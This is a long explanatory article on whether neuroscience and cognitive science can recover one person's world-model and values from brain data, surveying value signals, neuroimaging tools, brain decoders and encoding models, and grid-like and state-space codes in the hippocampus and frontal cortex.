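# Finding a person's world-model and values in the brain: what neuroscience and cognitive science can do, and how far they have to go

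## What it would take to find a person's world-model and values

Neuroscience and cognitive science study how a brain represents its surroundings and how it ranks the things that might happen next. Most of this work is about people, mice or monkeys in general. A narrower question is whether the same methods could recover, from one particular person's brain, what that person takes the world to be like and what they care about. Nobody has done this yet. Researchers have done many smaller things that look like steps towards it, but it is often hard to judge how much progress they represent.

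Suppose a woman turns down a better-paid job in another city. She expects that taking it would mean a higher salary, a four-hour journey to see her father, who is ill, and a new manager whom she has met once and did not much like. These expectations draw on her world-model, the learned internal structure with which a brain represents what exists, what causes what and what would follow from an action. Most of the model plays no part in this decision. She could also use it to predict what would happen if her brother moved in with their father, or if the local hospital closed. A researcher who recovered only her expectations about the job would have a small part of the model.

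To motivate a choice, her brain has to do more than forecast outcomes. It also has to mark them as good or bad, so that the thought of the new flat comes with a slight sinking feeling and the thought of staying comes with relief. We would also need to know what she would stand by on reflection. A year later she might say that she stayed for her father and would do it again, or she might conclude that she had been afraid of starting over and had mistaken the fear for duty. Her choice would be the same in either case, and the signal in her brain when she made it would quite possibly be the same too.

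We can learn little from the choice alone. A woman might stay because she loves her father and thinks he would cope badly alone, or because she cares mainly about money and thinks the new firm is about to go under. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that the available data fit several different answers equally well. The hope is that brain data would rule out some of the answers that behaviour leaves open.

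### Value, reward and valence

The word "value" causes much confusion here because neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, use it for a quantity. *Representations of Value in the Brain* defines it as an integration of whatever affects the desirability of a reward, such as its size, its probability, the delay before it comes and the effort it requires. Economic models of choice assume that a chooser can compare options such as a holiday and a pay rise on a single scale, or common currency, and that actions reveal where each option falls on it. "Subjective value", in the usage that *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* follows, refers to what a person chooses and implies nothing about conscious pleasure. Experimenters can measure it by seeing how much someone will bid for a snack in an auction.

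A value signal is neural activity that tracks the reward a brain expects from an option or situation. For example, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, respond to an odour that goes with a particular juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* recounts that the response to the reward weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The smell hasn't changed, but the juice is now worth less to the animal. *Economic and social values in the brain* separates value signals into experienced value (while someone receives or consumes a reward), anticipated value (while learning from rewards) and decision value (while choosing). The woman's pleasure on payday could easily differ from the weight she gives salary in her decision, so studying one provides only weak evidence about the other.

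A brain learns its value signals from rewards, and a reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action. Two people with much the same reward function could therefore learn quite different value signals. For example, nearly everyone finds sugar rewarding, but the smell of a particular bakery has value mostly for people who grew up near it.

Valence is how good or bad something is to a person at a given moment. Some writers use the term for how this feels, and others for how it steers behaviour. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, uses it in the second sense. Valence need not be conscious, since it can attach to an unconscious state and help bring that state into awareness. On this account, people facing a choice imagine the options, respond to each with positive or negative valence, and generally take the one that ranks highest unless an existing goal gets in the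 way. Valence is also separate from the urge to act. When a bear approaches, the same rapid appraisal produces the racing heart, the impulse to run and the badness of the fear, but the badness does not cause the impulse.

Carruthers points out that what a person believes changes valence. Wine tastes better to people who expect it to taste good, and a leap from an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper trusts the parachute. It is therefore hard to infer a person's values from valence without some knowledge of their world-model.

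Carruthers also holds that valence represents how good or bad things are, specifically their adaptive value. The rival view, imperativism, holds that valence is a command to have more or less of the experience itself. If that were right and all decisions rested on valence, every decision would aim at securing experiences for oneself, and even a perfect reading of the woman's valence would concern her own comfort and not her father's. Carruthers argues against imperativism, but adaptive value is still some way from what the woman would defend if she thought it over.

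Her values, in the everyday sense, are what she cares about, including what she would endorse on reflection. A value signal may be evidence about her values, but treating the signal as the values themselves is probably the easiest mistake to make in this field.

### Five questions for any result

Given a finding that seems to locate part of someone's world-model or values, it helps to ask:

1. Does the activity correlate with the model or value in question?
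2. Does changing the activity change choice or feeling?
3. Does the result hold for one named individual?
4. Does it hold outside the laboratory task?
5. Does it bear on what the person would endorse?

Correlation is the easiest of these to establish and to overrate. A larger reward tends to bring more attention and excitement as well as more value, so activity that rises with the reward could be tracking any of the three. The introduction to *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* notes that single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex often do not seem to encode value independently of other information. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value correlates in the orbitofrontal cortex, medial prefrontal cortex, dorsomedial striatum and mediodorsal thalamus. Correlation alone cannot show which of these four regions a choice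 depends on.

Experimenters therefore intervene. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, which gives some support to the idea that its value signals matter. Lesions and temporary inactivation of the same region have given conflicting results, including those of the inactivation paper just mentioned. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for modelling whole brains, gives a general reason to intervene. Different circuits can produce identical patterns of activity, so even very long passive recordings may not show how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. To learn whether one neuron drives another, experimenters have to stimulate the first while recording from the second. This mostly can't be done in living people, because magnetic stimulation through the skull and deep brain stimulation both act on large populations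 of cells.

Finding a particular person's world-model and values depends partly on how many hours that person is scanned. Some projects scan many people briefly, and others scan a few people for many hours. An average over thousands of brains can be reliable and still describe none of them well. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, public fMRI datasets usually have at most 10 to 20 hours per person, recorded in sessions of about an hour, though the most intensive reach 200 hours, or roughly twelve days of waking life. That may be plenty for mapping how one person's visual cortex responds to photographs, but it seems too little to find out how she weighs a parent's needs against her career, which might not come up once in the scanner.

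A related worry is that laboratory tasks differ from decisions in daily life. Someone in a scanner lies on their back, keeps their head still to within about a millimetre and chooses between snacks or gambles. The woman made her decision over several weeks, talked it through with friends and will probably never face it again. Recording in daily life is becoming possible for a very few people. Three people with paralysis have received a wireless implant from the company Neuralink, and together they had used it for more than 4,900 hours by the time Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. But the implant is designed to let them control a computer, and its electrodes sample only a small patch of brain.

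Endorsement is the hardest of the five. More electrodes would help with the other four, but a recording of a decision cannot contain the outcome of reflection that has not happened yet. At best, the recording could help researchers predict what she would conclude, and they could check that prediction only by having her reflect.

### The measuring tools

How well a study can answer these questions depends heavily on the instrument it uses. Most of the figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

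| Tool | Resolution | Coverage | Invasiveness | Living humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (voltage at the scalp) | About 1 cm or worse, pooling millions of neurons; milliseconds | Mainly the outer cortex | None | Yes, for hours or days |
| MEG (magnetic fields outside the head) | Coarser in space than fMRI; milliseconds | Broad | None | Yes |
| fMRI (blood oxygenation) | Usually a few millimetres; about 10 seconds | Whole brain | None | Yes, lying still |
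| Intracranial electrodes | Down to single neurons; milliseconds | Tiny patches, often around 100 neurons or fewer | Surgery | Yes, mostly in patients |
| Calcium imaging (proteins that glow when neurons fire) | Single neurons; tens of milliseconds or slower | Up to about a million neurons in mice | Genetic modification, usually with a window in the skull | No |
| Electron microscopy | About 10 nanometres; no activity | Whole fly brains; about 1 mm³ of human cortex | Needs dead or removed tissue | No |
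| Expansion microscopy (tissue swollen in a gel) | About 15 to 20 nanometres, with molecular labels; no activity | Small samples of mammalian brain at this resolution | Needs dead or removed tissue | No |

Non-invasive methods cover much or all of the brain, but the picture is blurred. Even at a fine resolution of one cubic millimetre, each fMRI voxel (the 3D equivalent of a pixel) pools the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The blood response that fMRI measures is so slow that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. EEG is fast enough to follow speech but has its own identifiability problem. IEEE's *Functional Neuroimaging* explains that many different arrangements of activity inside the head can produce the same pattern at the scalp.

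Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of the blur but cover very little of the brain. In one set of operations on eight patients, surgeons and researchers recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. That is a little over one in a billion of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Researchers also cannot place electrodes wherever their question requires. For electrodes on the brain's surface, clinical need determines the sites, and coverage varies from patient to patient (Acoustics Today, 2018).

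Microscopes can map wiring far more finely than any scanner, but only in tissue that is no longer part of a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of human brain activity will always have to compromise between detail and coverage, and think recording every neuron in a human brain will stay out of reach. If they are right, anyone who wants a full account of one person will have to infer much of it from incomplete measurements.

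### Who wants to know

Most neuroscientists who work on these problems are trying to learn how neural circuits produce perception, memory and choice, rather than to describe a person completely. Clinicians want better treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. Both groups also have reasons to want a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics.

A smaller group approaches the question from AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose behaviour fits human values and intentions. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) assessed a range of ways neuroscience might help. One is to infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, from artificial networks trained on similar tasks and from evolutionary comparisons. They place this approach at the level of what problem the brain is solving, rather than how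 its cells solve it, and they doubt that any one level of study will be enough. They also acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own kind, so they recommend copying selected traits rather than a whole mind. A companion essay in The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, lists how the brain balances competing sources of reward among the things scientists still understand poorly.

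Other alignment writers have more specific schemes. Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets what the first part learns to pursue. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, takes up this picture. June Ku has proposed deriving an idealised utility function from the inconsistent motives in an actual brain.

In a LessWrong post called *Neuroscience and Alignment*, Garrett Baker argues for studying the brain to give AI good values, and compares this with two alternatives. One is corrigibility, or building systems that accept correction, which Baker thinks needs a great deal of philosophical groundwork and would be awkward to implement in deep learning. The other is to control AI systems, or to use weaker ones to align stronger ones, which requires understanding inherently unpredictable machines. But the human brain is already a working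 example of a system with values. Researchers could therefore decode human values, or more likely whatever generates them, "directly from the source", and Baker expects this to be an "entirely scientific approach" with little philosophy in it.

The argument depends on Baker's stated hope that the brain contains clean values, or generators of values, that one could understand without understanding everything else. If it does not, Baker thinks neuroscience matters even more, because human morality would then need all of the brain's computations, ordinary training on human feedback would miss some of them, and only emulations of human brains would be aligned. This second part of the argument looks weaker, since a system might leave out some of what a brain does and still behave well enough. One commenter on the post also doubted that alignment requires emulation.

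A more basic objection in the replies is that Baker conflates two hypotheses. The first is that the brain represents values so cleanly that an investigator could find them by working up from the neural data. The second is that values can be separated from the rest only after someone has decided how to separate them, so the investigator must first say what counts as a value. Baker answered that neuroscience can also work from the top down, starting with a theory of what to look for. The commenter seems right to reply that this amounts to tackling the conceptual problem directly.

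Another reply argued that social pressures and biological limits shape a person's moral reasoning as a hole shapes a puddle, and that the same machinery in a vastly larger brain might take a different shape. Baker doubted that most people would lose a drive as basic as the one against killing friends and family. Baker added that the task is only to learn what does and does not determine a person's values, which is a technical matter and does not require working out what justice is. That is probably true for much of the research, but it is less convincing for the woman who stayed near her father. Fear of a new city may well have helped determine her choice, and no measurement of that fear would establish whether it is one of her values.

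## Reading sights and sentences from brain scans

A computer can draw a recognisable picture of two giraffes from the brain scan of a person looking at a photograph of them. This is decoding, or estimating from brain activity what a person sees, hears, intends or feels. Such results are weaker evidence than they seem that better scanners will make it possible to decode beliefs and values, mainly because of how the systems produce the pictures.

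### From voxels to a picture

*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most accurate of these systems, built at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The team trained it on the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people looked at photographs of everyday scenes in a powerful 7-tesla fMRI scanner for up to 40 hours each. Each person saw about 9,000 photographs that no one else saw, plus 1,000 that all eight saw. The team kept the shared 1,000 for testing, and most of the results are averages over four of the eight people.

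Each brain supplies about 40,000 voxels, mostly from areas involved in vision. No voxel in one brain has an exact counterpart in another, so Brain-IT sorts voxels by what they do. An earlier model from the same group had learned a description of each voxel from its responses to images. Some voxels respond to simple features in one part of the view, for example, and others to what the whole scene is about. Brain-IT groups similar voxels from all eight brains into 128 shared clusters, then represents the activity of each cluster as a list of 512 numbers.

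From these summaries, the system separately predicts the image's meaning and its layout (colours, edges and rough shapes). The meaning prediction is in the format of CLIP, an AI model that learned to match images with captions, and the layout prediction is in the format of an older image-recognition network. The layout prediction yields a small, blurry picture, 112 pixels on each side. A diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, starts from a noisy copy of this picture and finishes it, guided by the predicted meaning. Another image generator then smooths the textures and tidies details such as a cat's eyes.

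One standard test checks whether a reconstruction matches the right photograph better than it matches a single wrong one. Brain-IT passes the CLIP version of this test 96% of the time, but Beliy and colleagues warn that such two-way tests make the problem look closer to solved than it is. When they used 1,000 candidate photographs instead, the reconstructions for one participant matched the right one best 39% of the time. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, and three earlier systems scored 23% to 26%, but most of Brain-IT's reconstructions for that participant still failed. Some failed reconstructions had the right contents but the wrong layout, or the right layout but the wrong contents.

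Brain-IT's most impressive result may be how little data it needs from a new person. With one hour of scanning, it roughly matched leading earlier systems that used 40 hours, and even 15 minutes gave meaningful pictures. To adapt to a new person, the system relearns only the descriptions of that person's voxels and leaves everything else fixed. It therefore learns almost all of the relationship between brain activity and pictures from other people's data, and uses the hour of scanning mainly to identify which of the new person's voxels play which of the roles it has already learned.

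This works because visual areas are organised in much the same way across people. It is much less clear that the same shortcut would work for values. For example, the brain of the woman who turned down a job to stay near her ill father may well represent his illness, or her salary, in a way that depends on her own history, in which case a model trained on strangers would help less.

### How much the generator fills in

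Beliy and colleagues point out that diffusion models can produce realistic images with very little guidance from the brain. Their own comparisons give a rough idea of what the diffusion model contributes. It makes the picture easier to recognise but slightly less accurate in colour and brightness. From the initial blurry picture to the finished one, the two-way CLIP score rises from 86% to 96%, while the pixel-by-pixel correlation with the original photograph falls from 0.44 to 0.39.

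Someone looking at the finished picture cannot tell which details came from the brain and which the generator added. If the scan indicates "cat, left of centre, greyish", the generator will add whiskers, because cats in photographs have them. This does little harm when the aim is to recognise a cat. But a generator trained on millions of ordinary images will also tend to replace anything odd with something typical, which would do more harm in a study of how one person's world-model differs from the usual one.

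Language models can fill gaps in the same way. Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) presents a method that writes descriptions of short videos from fMRI. Linear models translate a person's brain activity into the features that a language model computes from captions. The method then repeatedly revises a candidate sentence to bring its features closer to the decoded ones. Six people watched 2,196 videos and later recalled some of them from memory, according to Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions*. The descriptions identified the right video about half the time while people were watching. For recalled videos, accuracy reached nearly 40% with 100 options in the best participants.

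The recall result matters because nothing was on the screen, so the scan must have contained something about the remembered scene. But the participants were recalling clips on request. In *Mind Captioning*, a page of answers about the study, Horikawa (2025) thinks further tests are needed before applying the method to dreams or mind-wandering, and cautions that biases in the model and the data could influence the results. A sentence such as "a dog chases a ball" specifies who does what to whom, but some of that structure may come from the language model, and more tests would be needed to establish whether it is also present in the brain activity.

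### Words on their way out

Two other projects decode language that people are producing. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tried to read silent speech from electrodes in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, in four volunteers with severe paralysis. According to Particle.news' *Stanford BCI Decodes Inner Speech, Tests First Mental-Privacy Safeguards*, accuracy reached 86% with a vocabulary of 50 words and about 74% with 125,000 when a cue told the volunteers what to imagine. For unstructured inner speech, accuracy was only just better than chance.

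The same study found that imagined and attempted speech produce overlapping signals. A decoder trained on attempted speech sometimes activated when volunteers only imagined a sentence. This is a privacy problem for people with implants, and the researchers tested safeguards against it. But these electrodes pick up words in a form close to speaking them. If the woman silently rehearsed "I can't leave Dad", a future decoder might catch the sentence, but it would not show whether she believed it or was trying it out as an excuse.

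Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes typed sentences from MEG recordings, which require no surgery. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 35 healthy volunteers, who memorised short sentences and typed them. Dolan reports in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* that, in the version of the study published in Nature Neuroscience in 2026, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average and 18% for the best participant. With EEG, the error was 65%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Dolan compares these results with a 2021 implant that decoded a paralysed man's attempted handwriting with under 6% of characters wrong.

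The second version of Brain2Qwerty used fewer people and recorded each for longer. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 39% for nine people, who typed 22,000 sentences over ten hours of recording each. The model combines information about characters, words and whole sentences, so the surrounding words can help it identify an ambiguous keystroke. This is sensible for a communication aid, since people usually want to type ordinary sentences, but it also means that a correct sentence may not have come entirely from the brain recording. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the system learns from typing, which its intended users cannot do.

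### Why a decoded thought is not a world-model

All four systems estimate what is going on in the brain during the recording, but most of a person's world-model is inactive at any moment. The woman knows roughly what would happen if the hospital near her father closed, but she may not think about it for months, and during that time a decoder would have nothing to find. If she did think about it in the scanner, the decoder might return a picture of a hospital or the words "he'd have to move in with me". The output would still lack the part of her world-model that led her from the closure to that conclusion, and that would lead her to a different one if her brother lived nearby.

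In principle, researchers could try to rebuild a person's world-model by asking her thousands of questions and decoding each answer from brain scans. But if she can speak, her spoken answers would be more accurate than anything decoded by the methods in this section. Decoding has a clear advantage for people who cannot communicate. It might also have an advantage for thoughts that people can't put into words or would rather hide, but researchers have the most trouble checking whether the decoder is right in those cases.

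Training these decoders also required known right answers. Brain-IT learned from scans paired with photographs, and Brain2Qwerty from recordings paired with keystrokes. No comparable set of recordings is labeled with people's actual values. Researchers could use choices or self-reports as labels, but the decoder would then learn to predict those, including any mistakes they contain.

Better scanners alone would not fix this. Recordings from single neurons get closer to how a brain represents meaning and the structure of a task, but experimenters still have to connect those recordings to something they already know.

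### Models that predict the scan

An encoding model works in the other direction and predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or does. This looks more promising for finding a world-model, because a good encoding model has to cover situations the person hasn't been tested on. Researchers can also use it to run thousands of simulated experiments with little effort. In mice, they have built a similar model of the visual cortex, called a digital twin, from recordings of single neurons.

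The most ambitious human example so far is TRIBE v2, also from Meta. It was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI data from 720 people, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images*. Existing AI models first turn video, sound and text into lists of numbers. Another network combines these and finds patterns that hold across people and tasks, then a final layer, specific to each person, predicts activity in 70,000 voxels. The previous version was trained on four people and covered only 1,000 voxels. Accuracy is still rising as the training data grow.

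TRIBE v2 predicts a group's average response better than most individual members' scans do. On one high-quality dataset, its predictions had twice the correlation with the average that the median participant's scan had. A single scan contains noise from heartbeats and head movements, so the prediction may well be more useful than another scan to a researcher who wants to know how people in general respond to speech. But averaging also removes individual differences, which we would want to keep if we were studying one particular woman. Brief fine-tuning on a person's own data improves the predictions for that person, but the correlation with the group average doesn't measure how much of her individuality they capture.

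There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that large models of brain data succeed because collective patterns of neural activity are much the same across individuals and similar across related tasks. If so, the models will learn best what people have in common, and a person's particular attachments might be among the last things they learn.

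### More hours from fewer people

Two new projects with similar names aim to supply more data. The Meta-funded Digital Brain Project (2026) received 58 applications and chose nine teams to collect and format human brain data, with up to $500,000 for each. Stanford announced a separate project, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), on 2 November 2026. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

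This would be an unusually large amount of data per person. *open-fmind* (cbarbano) describes a public collection of 322 existing fMRI datasets, in which the average participant contributed only about half an hour of data.

| Data | People | Total hours | Average hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 | Up to 320 | Up to 40 |
| TRIBE v2 training data | 720 | Over 1,000 | About 1.4 |
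| Open-fMIND | 11,379 | 6,044 | About 0.5 |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project (planned) | About 100 | About 14,000 | About 140 |

The Stanford team will scan the same people with 7-tesla fMRI, to locate brain activity, and with a wearable form of MEG, to time it. Each of the project's ten campaigns will add a new domain of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The researchers will test their models on conditions left out of training and on other groups' data, and will compare them with simpler models. They also plan to release their data and models to other researchers.

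The boldest part of the institute's plan is its "super-resolution hypothesis", which predicts that a model that has to match a person's fMRI, MEG and behaviour all at once will produce a more detailed picture of brain activity than any of these sources, comparable to what surgeons' electrodes could provide. Each extra source of data rules out some patterns of firing, but a great many others could still produce the same readings on both machines. The model would have to select among them using whatever regularities it had learned, much as Brain-IT's image generator fills in a cat's eyes. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in place.

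The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) notes that the project had not started scanning participants as of 11 November, when the team was waiting for ethics approval to recruit them. The article also quotes Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, on the further aim of predicting where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. That is a harder test than predicting a scan, because a model can predict activity from correlations alone, but it needs to get at least some of the causes right to predict the effect of an intervention.

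Our main doubt is whether the data will cover a person's values. A model trained on 140 hours of someone watching, remembering and describing could learn a great deal about how they perceive a scene, but it would learn about their values only if the later campaigns include choices that matter to them.

### Does prediction reveal what a brain is optimising?

Some researchers hope that encoding models will reveal the brain's objectives as well as its responses. They can train one artificial network to name objects and another to do something else, such as predict the next frame of a video, and compare how well each network's internal activity predicts the activity of neurons in a brain region. If the object-naming network predicts it better, that is some evidence that the region developed under pressure to recognise objects.

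Brain-Score is the best-known benchmark for such comparisons. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes how it works. Monkeys view images while researchers record from neurons in two visual areas, V4 and IT. The researchers then fit a linear regression on 90% of the images to predict each neuron's response from the artificial network's activity, and test it on the remaining 10%. They repeat this ten times with different splits. The overall score also includes how well the network predicts the timing of responses in IT and the choices people make when they name objects.

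*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault and colleagues, 2024) reported that Brain-Scores for vision had been flat for six years, and that networks with different training objectives fitted the neural data about equally well. The second finding is the more serious problem for inferring a brain's objective. If a network that learned to name objects and a network that learned without any labels predict the same neurons equally well, we can't tell from those neurons which objective, if either, shaped the brain. This is the identifiability problem again, and more recordings of the same kind might not solve it, because both networks might predict those equally well too.

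The scoring method may be partly to blame. A regression can give weight to the network features that match a neuron and little or none to the rest. For example, if a network tracks both an object's shape and the background's texture, but a brain area tracks only shape, the network could score very well even though half of what it does has no counterpart in that area.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada tested for this by reversing the comparison, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*. They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, and another 300 in altered styles such as outlines and drawings, to measure how well recorded neurons could predict the features of the AI models. The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' features. The researchers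 did not find the same imbalance when they compared neurons from one brain with neurons from another, which partly answers the objection that the missing features might exist in neurons that nobody recorded. They also found that the features shared with the brain were better at predicting human behaviour.

Since then, researchers have begun to score models in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses a combined score,

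B = 2FR / (F + R),

where F is the share of variation in the neurons that the model explains, and R is the share of variation in the model that the neurons explain. If F were 50% and R were 10%, a simple average would give 30%, but B would be about 17%. A model therefore can't make up for a large set of unbrainlike features by predicting neurons well.

Others would change the regression itself. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) notes that there is little consensus on how to compare models with brains, and proposes allowing only the kinds of mapping needed to match one animal's brain to another's. A stricter rule like this might distinguish objectives that look equal under a looser one. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) favours changing the models instead, by adjusting language models to match brain activity during natural tasks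 and then experimenting on them.

Since 2024, models have begun to predict responses across the whole brain, and their accuracy still improves with more data. But better prediction has not yet singled out an objective, and the reverse tests suggest that substantial differences remain despite good scores. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) defends prediction, arguing in part that approaches prioritising interpretable mathematics have consistently failed to predict large-scale neural activity. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), in The Transmitter, reports a November 2026 debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. The question about the body seems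 especially relevant to values, since thirst, for example, changes how much someone values juice.

If these methods eventually showed that the visual cortex optimises its predictions of what will come into view next, that would be a major discovery about how people learn their world-models. But it would reveal almost nothing about anyone's reward function. The woman and her brother could have visual systems that learned in exactly the same way and still disagree completely about whether she should have taken the job.

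## Maps of a task in the hippocampus and frontal cortex

The best evidence that researchers can locate part of a world-model grew out of experiments on rats in mazes. The psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats that had explored a maze could infer shortcuts to food and work out new routes when he blocked the old ones. He concluded that the brain holds a "cognitive map". *The hippocampus as a generative model* explains that such a map lets an animal predict the results of journeys, even ones it has never made.

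Researchers later found neurons that looked like parts of such a map. A place cell, in the hippocampus (a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe), fires when the animal is in one spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky, who discovered place cells, noted that things other than position also affected their firing. According to Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, researchers nevertheless spent more than 20 years trying to explain nearly all of the firing by position. Since the 1990s they have increasingly asked what else these cells map, and whether that includes things that are not places.

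### A grid for birds

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, tested this with cartoon birds that differed only in neck and leg length. Each bird was therefore a point on a two-dimensional plane, and a bird that changed shape moved across the plane in a direction set by the ratio of leg growth to neck growth. According to *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, participants first learned that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined it changing in the same way for four more, and then chose the symbol it would have reached.

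fMRI cannot show a single grid cell, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign. A lattice of triangles looks the same after every turn of 60°. If grid cells contribute to the scanner signal, it might therefore rise and fall six times as the direction of travel turns through a full circle:

signal(θ) = b + A cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of travel, b is the average signal, A is the strength of the six-fold pattern and φ is the orientation of the person's grid. If φ is 10°, the signal should peak at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and dip halfway between the peaks. Because φ differs from person to person, researchers typically estimate it from part of a person's data, then use the rest to check whether directions near a predicted peak produce more signal than directions near a predicted dip. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* looks for candidate regions by fitting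 a sine and a cosine that repeat every 60°, which together determine A and φ. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* instead compares patterns across voxels. Two journeys whose directions differ by a multiple of 60° should produce more similar patterns than two journeys whose directions don't.

Constantinescu and colleagues found the six-fold signal in much the same regions that show it when people navigate real or virtual space, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. The signal is good evidence that the participants' brains had combined two features into something like a plane, since someone who attended only to necks would not be expected to produce it.

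The signal is much weaker evidence about grid cells. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated three ways in which grid cells might produce it. Some grid cells are also tuned to head direction, and if their preferred directions line up with the grid, more cells will fire when the animal moves along it. Alternatively, moving along the grid might activate the same few cells at short intervals, so that they respond less. Or neighbouring cells might have overlapping lattices, so that their activity would not average out across a small patch of brain. All three can work under ideal conditions, but the strength of the signal varied by orders of magnitude. Head-direction tuning explained it best, and the available cell recordings were not enough to tell whether the weaker response to repeated activation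 plays a part. The signal also depended on the route, so a weak one might reflect how people moved rather than the lack of a map.

It is also unclear what would take the place of head direction when someone imagines a bird's neck growing. Raithel and Gottfried point out that fMRI studies unexpectedly found grid-like signals in the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, well away from the regions where researchers first discovered grid cells in rodents.

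Later results are mixed. The vowel study reported patterns that were not hexagonal. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* describes its evidence for a grid-like code as incomplete. In the parietal study, people transferred what they had learned to a rotated version of the task before the grid-like code had adjusted, which suggests they could use the new map without it.

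*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) is the extension that comes closest to values. Participants followed journeys through a plane of emotions, with valence on one axis and arousal (how calm or stirred up an emotion is) on the other. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed a six-fold signal both for changing faces and for sequences of phrases. But this signal was independent of what participants did, and a separate signal, related to distance, predicted their judgments on each trial. Participants were also following emotions as concepts. Someone can know where grief lies on such a plane without grieving, so we can learn little from the map about what is good or bad for that person at the moment.

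### Hidden states

Much of what people know is about what leads to what, which does not fit on a plane. A map of this knowledge consists of states and the transitions between them. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* gives the example of someone at a street crossing. If they step out, they reach the far pavement with probability 0.6 and the hospital with probability 0.4. If they wait, they stay where they are. One theory holds that the orbitofrontal cortex represents this kind of structure, especially when the current state is hidden, meaning that the person cannot identify it from what they perceive at that moment.

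Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, tested the theory on 27 people. Each picture showed a face laid over a house, and participants judged whether one of the two was young or old. They kept judging the same category until the age changed, then switched to the other category on the next trial. Nothing on the screen told them which to judge, so they had to remember the current category, the previous category and the previous age. Together with the current age, these made four facts with two possible values each, giving 2⁴ = 16 states. Each state could lead to exactly two others.

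A classifier picked the right state from patterns of orbitofrontal activity 12.2% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. This is far from reading someone's mind, but the link with participants' mistakes suggests that the signal played a part in how they did the task. When participants made a mistake, the classifier's accuracy fell to 4.2%, from 11% over the previous five trials. People whose states were easier to decode also made fewer mistakes, and participants were better at moving between two states when the brain patterns for those states were similar.

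Schuck and colleagues also tried other maps. One replaced the facts about the previous trial with irrelevant facts from two trials back, and accuracy fell to 8.1%. Another left out the current age, which the classifier had failed to find in the orbitofrontal cortex. This map had eight states, and accuracy was 16.7%, against 12.5% for guessing. Perhaps participants treated the current age as part of their response and used only eight states. The 16-state map did somewhat better relative to chance, but both maps fitted the data, even though the experimenters had written the rules of the task.

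Where the brain represents hidden states is less certain than the title of the study implies. *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* found only limited evidence of them in the orbitofrontal cortex, although expected value was easy to detect there. The regions that did represent hidden states more closely resembled the lateral prefrontal and parietal areas that other researchers have linked to cognitive control. Different tasks may well use different circuits.

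### A worked example with six states

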